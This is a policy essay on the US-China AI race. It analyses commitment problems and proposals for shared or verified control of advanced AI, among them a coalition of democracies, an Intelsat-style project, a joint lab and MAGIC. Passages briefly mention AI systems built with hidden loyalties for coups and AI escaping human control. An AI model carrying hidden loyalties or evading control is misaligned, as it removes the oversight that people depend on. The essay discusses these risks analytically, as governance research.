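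Accurate information about the present did not end the fear, because Washington was also afraid of what Moscow might do later. The same could happen with AI, since satellite images of Chinese data centres can show that China is behind but not that it will stay behind. The missile gap supports the fear explanation in one respect, because a false belief about a rival drove a build-up. It also suggests that such a belief has to be corrected early, before armies, companies and politicians have committed to the build-up.

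Neither case involved a commercial market like AI's. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is useful throughout the economy rather than being a specific weapon. If these programmes outlived the fears behind them without a consumer market, AI development, which has one, would very probably outlive the fears behind it too.

### Simulation games

Researchers can ask people to play governments in a game, since they can't remove fear from real governments to see what happens. The best-known game of this kind is *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play countries such as the US and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The teams decide what to research, how to treat their rivals and how much to spend on safety as AI becomes more powerful.

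Gruetzemacher, Avin and two co-authors (2025) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and the interests of companies and governments often conflicted. Teams repeatedly reached international agreements, but these were not always robust. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

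The games show that people can quickly talk themselves into a race even when they know how dangerous it is, but not why real governments race. The designers decide what AI can do and how quickly it improves, so if they make AGI enormously powerful, they have already given players much of the reason to fear a rival that gets it. The findings also come from facilitators' observations rather than a controlled comparison, and players don't face the real consequences of losing.

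The research organisation RAND has run a larger series of exercises, with 52 two-hour sessions in a year covering nine different crises, according to Girven. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how a simulated national security adviser presents the crisis, and players diagnose what it means and discuss how the United States should respond. Girven writes that the aim is preparation, not prediction. The exercises are useful practice for officials, but they weren't designed to tell fear apart from the hope of gain as a motive.

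Surveys can vary the circumstances more systematically. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and in how much control humans kept. People who thought AI was beneficial were much more likely to support its military use. To the researchers' surprise, people who thought AI was risky were also more likely to support it. That fits the idea that people want their own side to have a technology because it is dangerous. But the survey asked about military AI rather than a race to AGI, and the officials who would decide may not share the public's views.

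A more direct experiment would give all officials the same American lead, but tell some that China was sprinting and others that inspectors had confirmed it had stopped. Telling some officials that no lead could be decisive would also separate fear of domination from the wish to be first.

### What would remain without fear?

Without fear of the other side, most of the race's money and much of its pace would probably remain. The Defense Department asked for about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, more than double its request of three years earlier. Stargate's private backers plan to spend $500 billion over four years, which is about 70 times the department's request each year. This comparison understates the government's role, since it also restricts chip exports and speeds up the construction of data centres. But private companies pay for most American AI, and they would still want customers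 without the rivalry, just as China would still want AI in its factories and hospitals.

If the two governments stopped fearing each other, the parts of the race they control directly would be the most likely to shrink. Washington would have less reason to restrict Chinese access to chips, and Beijing would have less reason to replace American chips at great expense. Military projects might also slow down. But if the American government mainly wants dominance, even these parts would change little.

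Fear may matter most because it stops governments from slowing companies down. A company that takes extra precautions risks losing customers to a competitor that doesn't, so many firms might prefer a rule that binds them all. Only governments can impose one, and in Washington the usual objection is that China would not follow it. Trump raised much the same objection when Amodei, Musk and Altman said they wanted to go more slowly. A believable guarantee against Chinese dominance would remove that objection, but companies would still have their reasons to compete.

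Even without the fear of China, opponents of regulation would have other arguments. In the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, Altman linked light regulation to the success of small businesses, and Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that the law might protect the use of AI as free expression. Removing the fear would therefore do little by itself to slow American companies. It would make rules to slow them easier to pass, but Congress would still have to choose to pass them.

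## Why is a promise not to dominate hard to believe?

If a government about to gain a decisive lead promised not to abuse it, its rival would have good reason to doubt the promise, even if the people who made it were sincere. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states fight, since both sides lose so much by fighting that two rational governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement they both prefer. One of his two answers is the commitment problem, in which both governments can see a good settlement, but at least one will have reason to break it later and nobody can stop that government from doing so.

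### Fearing the peace

The problem is clearest when a state's rival is growing stronger. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two states share an income of 1 a year, and each values a year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, and the winner would keep all the income for good. Next year its chance will fall to 10 percent. A war would cost it 0.5.

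If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus 0.5, which is 4.5. If it waits, the rising state can demand 95 percent of the income from next year on, because the remaining 5 percent is worth as much to the declining state as a war it would probably lose. Even if the rising state hands over all of this year's income to keep the peace, waiting is worth only 1.45. So the declining state attacks, although an equal split for ever would have given each side 5, more than either can expect from war. The rising state might gladly agree to that split today, but next year it would have reason to demand more.

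In general, Fearon shows that the declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later (0.5 and 0.9 in the example), δ is the weight each side gives to next year (0.9), and c is the declining state's cost of war (0.5). The left side comes to 0.31 and the right side to 0.005. A bigger shift in power makes an attack more likely, and a costlier war makes it less likely.

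The declining state in this model fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, though it doesn't expect the rival to attack. Unlike the security dilemma, this commitment problem remains even if both states know each other's motives perfectly. Fearon therefore doubts that a pure stag hunt between two states would be hard to solve, since they could talk. If he is right, better communication between Washington and Beijing would fix only the easier part of their problem.

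Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if Russia never attacked, it would have been able to push harder in the Balkans, which could have destabilised Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing." He claims that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

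### A country close to superintelligence

Suppose the United States is a year away from superintelligence and China is well behind. Washington promises to leave China's government, territory and trade alone. It has good reason to make this promise and mean it, because China can still retaliate, steal the model or sabotage the data centres. A year later, the United States has an AI that can defeat all of those responses, so it would lose very little by breaking the promise. It might ask for a concession on Taiwan and then another on trade, and China would have to accept each one. Chinese leaders can foresee this, so they discount the promise from the start. Vowing to resist later wouldn't help, because Washington would know that by then China would be better off giving in.

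In the numerical example, a decisive advantage means the rising state is certain to win from next year on. Waiting is then worth at most 1, this year's income, so the declining state should fight now if its losses from a war would be less than 4. Losses from a nuclear war would be far greater. But China has less destructive ways to act early, such as speeding up its own programme, theft and sabotage. The commitment problem can therefore produce a race even when war is too destructive to consider.

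Some writers think it could produce a war as well. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, September 2026) cites an FP Analytics report on what Beijing might do if it thought American companies were close to AGI. According to the report, Beijing could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the American advantage became durable. Bauschard suggests that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window."

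The problem is more severe the further and faster power shifts. Bauschard argues that factories, energy, engineers and logistics will still matter in war, and asks what advantage a lead in AI would give. If a better model changes the odds only a little, so that p₂ is close to p₁, even a rather weak promise might be enough.

Fearon mentions two possible solutions. A third party could guarantee the agreement, but no third party is strong enough to discipline both the United States and China. Alternatively, the rising state could give away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too, and sometimes did.

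But concessions can create a commitment problem too. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few tiny Finnish islands that he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared he would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. American officials could object to giving China chips for the same reason. Fearon notes that this obstacle arises only if the smallest possible transfer makes a sudden, large difference to who would win a war. Governments can trade chips in small batches, so no single shipment has to be dangerous, but a finished superintelligent model is harder to hand over gradually.

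### Amodei's coalition of democracies

The best-known promise of this kind comes from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to any country that supported the coalition's strategy. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits." He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991," after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

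The offer to share benefits is easier to believe than the promise not to dominate. A new medicine is usually cheap to copy once it has been invented, so a dominant coalition would lose little by sharing it. The coalition would lose more by restraining itself, because it would have to pass up things it wanted and could easily take. To get the benefits, an adversary would also have to stop competing, which would leave it with little means of holding the coalition to the bargain.

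The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objects to the plan for a different reason. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that if the West adopts it, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects someone to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and both sides would then lose massively, whoever built it. If he is right, it hardly matters whether the winner would keep its promises, because it could not control the AGI it had built.

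Tegmark instead proposes that each country develop "tool AI," which people can control and use for specific purposes, and hold back AGI until developers can show it is safe. Neither country would have to trust the other, because each would adopt these rules to protect itself, as it already does with medicines and aircraft. This avoids the commitment problem, but only if both governments are convinced that they couldn't control AGI. A government that thought it could control AGI would still be tempted to build it, and its rival would still have reason to worry.

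Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if one country's military alone controlled powerful AI, a war against it would be like one between humans and mice. He wants AI to help the intelligence services of democracies "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside." He also describes, without quite endorsing it, the view that people can no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. China's leaders could reasonably conclude from this that a victorious coalition would try to remove them.

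In June, Amodei offered more reassurance in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that each member of the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs and that, ideally, the whole world would join. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and the coalition would try to "contain and outcompete" regimes that didn't. The promise of sovereignty therefore applies to members, and the Chinese government could join only by giving up methods it may consider essential to its survival.

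By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible." But Bauschard explains that Amodei thought American companies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. He still wanted to deny China chips, so the plan was meant to restrain American companies while keeping China behind them.

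### Reactions in China and elsewhere

The Chinese government responded to Amodei's essay within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, although Amodei doesn't speak for the American government. The foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, told the state-run *Global Times* that Amodei was trying to slow China down and widen the American lead while admitting he would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

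Two days later, the same newspaper published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which reported that Chinese experts saw little difference between Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't. The experts thought both camps wanted to contain China. State media would probably have attacked almost any American plan that included chip controls. But Fearon's argument would also lead us to expect Xiang's complaint, because a country that first widens its lead will need the other's cooperation less.

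By contrast, Anthropic argues in *2028* that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. A strong country can often get better terms, and China may have little reason to negotiate if it expects to catch up. But the same lead makes an American promise of restraint harder to believe. The lead could help with talks where both sides already want the same thing, such as keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, while making an agreement about power less likely.

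Allies might have doubts too. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amodei had published his proposal for a coalition to share the benefits of AI the day before. If the order made no exception for allies, they saw how quickly Washington could withdraw those benefits.

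Allies have some power over the United States for now, because Dutch and Taiwanese companies make machines and chips that American AI companies depend on. A coalition in which several countries can cut off the leader's supplies is less frightening than a leader acting alone. That protection would weaken if superintelligence helped the United States make its own versions of these machines and chips.

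Countries outside the coalition would have even less say. Amodei wants to make the disadvantages of staying out clear to them, so they would join partly under pressure. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, wants verification and a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. The magazine Current Affairs attacks the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, noting that the United States had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. The article is a polemic, but even governments that reject its politics can see that democracies also use force against weaker states.

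### Who will control the AI later?

A promise also depends on who is in power when it has to be kept. In the earlier example of lasting restraint, a country preferred to race if it saw more than a one-in-four chance that restraint would break down and leave it at its rival's mercy. Suppose that each of the next three American governments has a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise. The chance that at least one of them breaks it is 27 percent, which would be enough to make China prefer to race. American AI policy has already changed after a single change of government. The Trump administration abandoned Biden's worldwide chip rule within four months of its publication.

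AI could also allow a small group to take power without an election. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. The paper describes three ways to do this. A head of government could deploy AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that the army or the civil service later relied on. Or a few people at a company or in government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

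Amodei has similar fears about governments and AI companies, including his own industry's power to influence its users. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he worries about too few "fingers on the button," since a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's help. In June he suggested giving a court or a legal review panel an off switch for autonomous weapons.

These dangers also weaken promises to other countries, because a coup could leave Beijing relying on people it had never negotiated with to keep Washington's word. Even without a coup, a president who no longer needs thousands of officers could more easily break an agreement those officers support. Washington has at least as much reason to doubt a promise from Beijing, where no independent court or elected opposition could hold Xi Jinping or his successor to it.

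Better safeguards at home would only partly help. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States but thinks there is a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries. Such a law would protect Americans from their own government, but it would not protect China.

### Secret knowledge about encryption

Some advantages consist of knowledge, which is much harder for outsiders to see than a data centre. Suppose an American company uses AI to find a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It tells the US government first, then publicly announces that the weakness exists without naming the algorithm or revealing its method.

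Washington might brief its closest allies, but other governments would have to rely heavily on trust. They couldn't be sure which of their systems were vulnerable, or whether American intelligence agencies would exploit those systems before they were replaced.

Keeping the method secret would be reasonable, because publishing it would help criminals and hostile governments. The announcement would also be some evidence of good faith, since someone who wanted only to exploit the weakness would keep quiet. But the company couldn't easily prove that nobody was using the discovery. It could show that the method works by breaking a test key without explaining how, but no similar demonstration would show that an intelligence agency had left everyone else's keys alone. A government that secretly had a superintelligent model would have the same difficulty proving its restraint.

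### Five tests for an institution

An institution meant to reduce fear has to keep working after power shifts, when the country that is ahead has less reason to cooperate. Proposals for shared laboratories and verified limits differ in how they would do this, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. Can each side see what the other does? Amodei's evaluators would have access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has committed to admitting them. They would check safety practices and how the company trains its models. China would also want to know what the American military did with the finished models, which inspectors at a company might never see.

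2. Does it limit what a leader can do with a lead? A country can dominate others in full view of inspectors. A rival with an equally good model, or a supplier that can still cut off the leader's chips, restrains it more reliably than a written pledge.

3. Does it protect a party that held back if another cheats? Protection of this kind lowers the amount of trust a country needs before it can afford restraint. It has to be in place beforehand, because a country that has already fallen far behind may be unable to collect what others owe it.

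4. Can it outlast a change of government? A new president or party leader may want to leave. If a country could gain a decisive advantage six months after leaving and the others would need a year to catch up, the right to leave would make the agreement unsafe from the beginning.

5. Who prevents the institution itself from dominating? An institution that controlled the most capable AI would have the power its members feared in each other, and its director or a majority of its members might use it. The two superpowers could also use it together. Tegmark expects that once the United States and China have adopted safety standards, they will have reason to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into accepting them. That might reassure Washington and Beijing, but other countries would then face two dominant powers acting together.

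## Could the rivals share control of the most powerful AI?

In 1950 France feared that West Germany would use the coal and steel of the Ruhr to rearm. France could put little trust in a German promise not to do so, because a stronger Germany would have less reason to keep it. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, instead proposed putting both countries' coal and steel under a common authority, which he said would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible." Several writers want governments to share control of the most powerful AI in a similar way, rather than promise not to abuse it.

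### How France and West Germany pooled coal and steel

In 1951, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work the next year. Companies kept their mines and steel mills, but a nine-member High Authority could demand information from them, tax their output and fine them. The treaty forbade its members to take instructions from governments, and they decided by majority vote. Ministers had to approve some of the High Authority's most important measures, a court heard complaints, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss the whole High Authority.

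France gained some control over German steel and secure access to German coal. West Germany gained equality, because the Allies had been limiting its steel output since the war and the new rules bound France too. France also had good reason to act early, because it expected the Americans to let German industry recover soon. It traded control it was about to lose for weaker control that might last. West Germany, the rising country, accepted limits before it had risen, which is one way around Fearon's commitment problem.

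The circumstances were unusually favourable. West Germany had no army and was occupied by Allied troops. The United States protected both France and West Germany, helped to pay for their recovery and pressed them to agree. Both governments feared the Soviet Union. They still disputed the Saar, a coal region under French control, but agreed that the treaty would not prejudge its future.

Washington and Beijing have no such protector, and no common enemy unless they come to see uncontrolled AI as one. On safety, they "each see the other as the problem," according to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). So far they have agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The nearest equivalent to the old limits on German steel is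 the American chip controls, which Washington could offer to lift. But Washington has less reason to trade away its controls than France had, because France expected to lose its control soon, while Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the chip controls could hold China back for years.

AI is also harder to pool than steel, because a thief could copy a finished model far faster than anyone could copy a steel mill. Even in Europe, governments kept the final decision on matters important to them. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, the High Authority asked for crisis powers, and the ministers refused.

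### A coalition led by the United States

The most detailed design for an AI project comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI. Its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, uses Intelsat as its model. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites.

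The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. China could join later as an ordinary member. Members would buy shares in the project.

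| Holder | Share of ownership |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| For sale to later members, including companies | 23% |

To be in good standing, a country would have to refrain from attacking members and get the project's permission before training any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations.

Owners would get votes according to their shares, except that companies would get none. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including which company builds the AI, what principles it follows, when to deploy a model and which countries are in good standing, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these decisions, and so could any four of the other founders.

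The draft treaty that accompanies the proposal weakens these limits on American power. It requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision and omits the condition about founders. If companies bought the whole 23 percent on sale, and only shares with voting rights counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make even major decisions alone. Better drafting could fix this. China could not block a major decision alone even if it bought every share on sale.

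The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that nobody could decrypt them without six of the nine founders.

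Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with fuller notes, suggests a standard method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. It works because two points determine a straight line, three a parabola, and six a curve of the fifth degree. The secret key is the height at which such a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder gets one other point on the curve. Any six founders can draw the curve and find the key, while five learn nothing about it. In practice the calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. But the computers have to unlock the model to run it, so a government that seized a working data centre might still get a usable copy.

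MacAskill concedes that the United States might well refuse to let other countries switch off its data centres. Instead, each founding country could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. That would protect the allies less, because an American government that broke the agreement would keep its own chips.

### What Intelsat's record shows

Intelsat is evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control of an important technology, and do it quickly. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes its history. Congress called for a global satellite system in August 1962, and the founding countries signed an interim agreement two years later. By 1969 its satellites covered every continent, in time to broadcast the first Moon landing.

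The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the extra votes it needed fell to 8.5 percent for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

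In the interim agreement, the United States also promised to give up power later by negotiating a permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. The permanent agreement capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent and took management of the system away from the American company that had run it.

But all the parties had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was promising to share an advantage it would partly lose anyway. Forethought acknowledges that Washington may be less willing to make such a promise if its dominance in AI is growing. The draft treaty for the AI project sets the deadline for agreeing permanent arrangements at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner. If AGI led to an intelligence explosion, the negotiations could take place just when the project, and the country with most of its votes, had the least need to compromise.

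The United States wanted Intelsat to bring it a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, not to reassure its rival. It kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because it thought the Soviets might delay them. In 1971 the Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, which stayed small. The history is therefore much better evidence that the United States can share power with its allies than that such an arrangement would calm China.

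### Would the coalition make China feel safer?

For the allies, the coalition does fairly well on the five tests of an institution. They could see what the project was doing and would have votes, switches and pieces of the key. They could also stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines. If they formed a bloc before approaching Washington, as Forethought recommends, they could use that threat to get better terms. Europe considered a similar threat in the 1960s but had to drop it because its satellite technology was too far behind.

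China would have much less protection. As a country in good standing, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a small share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. In return, it would stop training its own most advanced models. If the coalition later broke its promise, China would have no comparable model of its own. If China refused the deal, members would exclude it from all trade related to AI. By contrast, if an American president wanted to leave, half of the project's data centres would still be on American soil.

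Beijing would also notice that Forethought recommends the plan to Washington as a way to "entrench its dominance in AI." Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why outsiders would have reason to worry. If the first AGI project went through a large intelligence explosion, it could become a world government in practice, because nobody else could resist it. MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that countries outside the project need large benefits and credible reassurance, but are reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. Without such power, China could hardly enforce any assurances it received.

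A coalition could arguably still reassure China somewhat. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies. An American president would find it hard to involve allies and companies in a planned surprise attack while keeping it secret. The partners would also have to tell one another the start date, compute and data sources of each large training run. They could share some of this evidence with China without revealing how the model worked.

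These are good reasons for Beijing to prefer a coalition to a secret American project, but not to the present situation, in which several companies compete and no government controls the best model. Belfield accepts that the partnership would extend the chip restrictions that keep China from competing at the frontier, and that adversaries could feel threatened. His version would also restrain Washington less than Forethought's, because he expects the United States to house the computers and make the final decisions after consulting its allies, who could complain or withdraw if they objected.

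### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

Goldstein and Salib want China inside the project from the beginning. They reject a simpler plan in which each country would promise to give the other its best model. Either could break that promise by building a better model in secret and handing over a worse one. If both countries did their most advanced work in the same laboratory, each would know that it had the best model.

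The laboratory would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and hire the best researchers from both. The two governments would put their AI investments into it, which could soon give it more compute than any other developer. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions suited to each country's politics and values. The two countries would split roughly equally the compute used to run the models.

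Making two versions would be easy compared with dividing the compute, which Goldstein and Salib call perhaps the most ambitious feature of the plan. Suppose the United States has 78 percent of the world's AI compute, which was its share of new compute in the first half of 2026, and China has 10 percent. An equal division would give each of them 44 percent, so the United States would have to hand over about a third of the world's AI compute, more than three times what China has now. That would require Washington to reverse its chip controls rather than just relax them.

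The proposal doesn't cover votes, ownership or the location of the computers. Equal votes would be the obvious choice for two rivals, but would let either one halt the work. Location matters even more. If China's half of the chips were in the United States, a new president could cut off Chinese users almost at once. If that half were in China, Beijing would keep it whatever happened to the agreement. That arrangement would be much more likely to survive a change of government, but Congress would be very unlikely to approve it.

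If it worked, the laboratory would do more than the other designs to remove each superpower's fear of the other, because both would have the same base model and a similar number of chips to run it on. If one left, the other would keep the latest shared model. Staff from both countries could see how the laboratory trained the model.

The greater danger comes from outside the joint laboratory, because the plan depends on the laboratory staying ahead of everyone else. Google or Anthropic might overtake it, or one of the governments might take the shared AI model and secretly improve it on hidden chips. Such a project would start at the frontier, whereas a secret project would normally have to catch up first. During an intelligence explosion, a few months of secret work might be enough to gain a decisive advantage. If the partnership collapsed instead, the two rivals would be almost exactly level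 and would know it, which leads rivals to race harder in the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager.

Before Goldstein and Salib made their proposal, Belfield called a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable." He pointed out that rivals have worked together on the International Space Station, but that it has far fewer military uses than advanced AI. He was also worried about espionage. Espionage is less of a concern if the laboratory gives both countries everything it makes. Goldstein and Salib even count leaks between the two sides as an advantage, because a discovery that both know about gives neither a lead. But third parties could still steal from the laboratory, and researchers could learn things about the other country's chips and security that its government never meant to share.

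Other countries might also fear a joint laboratory more than the present rivalry. They can now turn to one superpower for help against the other. If the two shared the only superintelligence, a country that displeased both would have no one strong enough to help it.

### One developer for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution, jointly owned by its members, that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), adds a worldwide cap on the compute anyone else could use.

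Any country could join MAGIC. Members would ban training runs of more than about 10²⁴ calculations outside MAGIC, require cloud companies to block them, and check that other members were doing the same. They would deny advanced chips to countries that refused. This limit was strict even in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which by Belfield's figures took about 20 times as much computation. Forethought's proposed limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

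MAGIC would work in an isolated, heavily guarded facility in a neutral country such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would allow more variety in research but be harder to secure. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe before making anything more powerful. If it couldn't prove them safe, it would stop and wait for new ideas. All members would share the results, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines, but many would have no access to the research itself.

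The proposal addresses the fear of a rival state more directly than the coalition does, because neither superpower would own the best model. But Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule, so it isn't clear who would control a superintelligence that MAGIC built. If every country had an equal vote, the others could outvote the United States and China combined. If the two superpowers each had a veto, either could block anything MAGIC tried to do, including using its AI against anyone who cheated.

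MAGIC's caution would also limit how well it could protect its members. If one country secretly broke the ban while MAGIC was waiting for a proof of safety, that country might overtake MAGIC, and the members that had kept the ban would have no advanced model of their own. Members could not easily monitor MAGIC, because the guards and isolated computers that kept out thieves would also keep out most of their officials.

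Later work places the global project after an agreement to restrict advanced AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses conditions under which countries could relax such an agreement. One condition, which Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, is that a cautious, globally monitored project must exist. This order seems more sensible, since governments would already have some practice in checking on one another. But the 2026 paper also warns that such a project might need unprecedented coordination and could become powerful relative to any one of its members.

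Rendall and colleagues compare proposals for a worldwide AI monopoly to the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch Plans of 1946, in which Americans proposed international control of dangerous atomic work, and expect some of the same obstacles. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first, and neither would give way. The country with the best AI would face a similar choice. If it handed over its models before MAGIC could enforce the ban, it would give up its lead for very little protection, but until it did, its rivals would have reason to keep racing.

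### Power, secrets and delay

All these projects would create some of the concentrated power they are meant to prevent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which examines a project under the direct control of the American government, warns that such a project could do more harm to national security than the status quo if it were not cautious and secure enough. Several companies now work at the frontier, so an error or abuse by one leaves the others in place.

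Belfield admits that his partnership might reduce the number of projects from about four to one. He replies that the enormous cost of training is already concentrating AI development in very few organizations, and that governments answer to more people than companies do. Forethought would also forbid the project to build AI loyal to any one country or person. The rule would be valuable if members could verify compliance, but whoever trains the AI is best placed to hide a loyalty in it. Forethought's draft treaty also lacks a court that could overrule the project's officials and an assembly that could dismiss them, both of which the Coal and Steel Community had.

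Secrets are harder to keep when more countries share them. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who worked on the Manhattan Project and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield adds that several Americans also spied for the Soviets. He responds to the concern by noting that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its allies, and that American agencies could run security for a joint AI project. He thinks the necessary precautions, such as windowless offices and intrusive background checks, would slow research and make recruiting harder. Secrecy can also increase fear, and he thinks it contributed to the false alarm over the missile gap.

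Delay is a serious risk if anyone outside the project is still racing. Forethought worries that bureaucracy could let competitors overtake the project, or lead to incompetent decisions that allow AI to escape human control. It therefore proposes giving other countries influence over only a few major questions, so that the United States can settle the rest quickly. But the more the United States decides alone, the less its partners can reassure anyone else. The F-35 fighter programme, Belfield's nearest comparison, ran late and notoriously over budget even with the United States in charge. If a ban on outside development held, slow decisions would matter much less and might even give researchers more time to make the AI safe.

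The designers of these projects have doubts about them. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to MAGIC. Belfield ranks an allied project as less feasible than either a private or a national one. MacAskill calls the details of his own plan "almost certainly off-base." In the version with fuller notes, he says he has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all. This is because he now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that companies will learn to align AI for commercial reasons. Forethought says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that most of the work in the series belongs to a line of research it does not currently plan to pursue.

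MacAskill still thinks a detailed plan is worth having ready in case some event suddenly makes governments willing to consider one. A frightening accident with AI might have that effect on both Washington and Beijing. But neither could safely put its best researchers and chips into a shared project without a way to check whether the other was training a better model elsewhere.

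## Could verified limits make it safe to hold back?

Under an agreement on limits, the United States and China would keep their own AI projects but cap what those projects may do, and each would let the other check that it was complying. They would not have to merge their companies or share their best models. Good checks would make each side more confident that the other was holding back, and in a trust dilemma, enough confidence makes restraint the better choice.

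In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a full draft of such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the training of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about AI that escapes human control. But if neither superpower trained a superintelligence, neither could use one against the other, so the agreement would also reduce each side's fear of being dominated.

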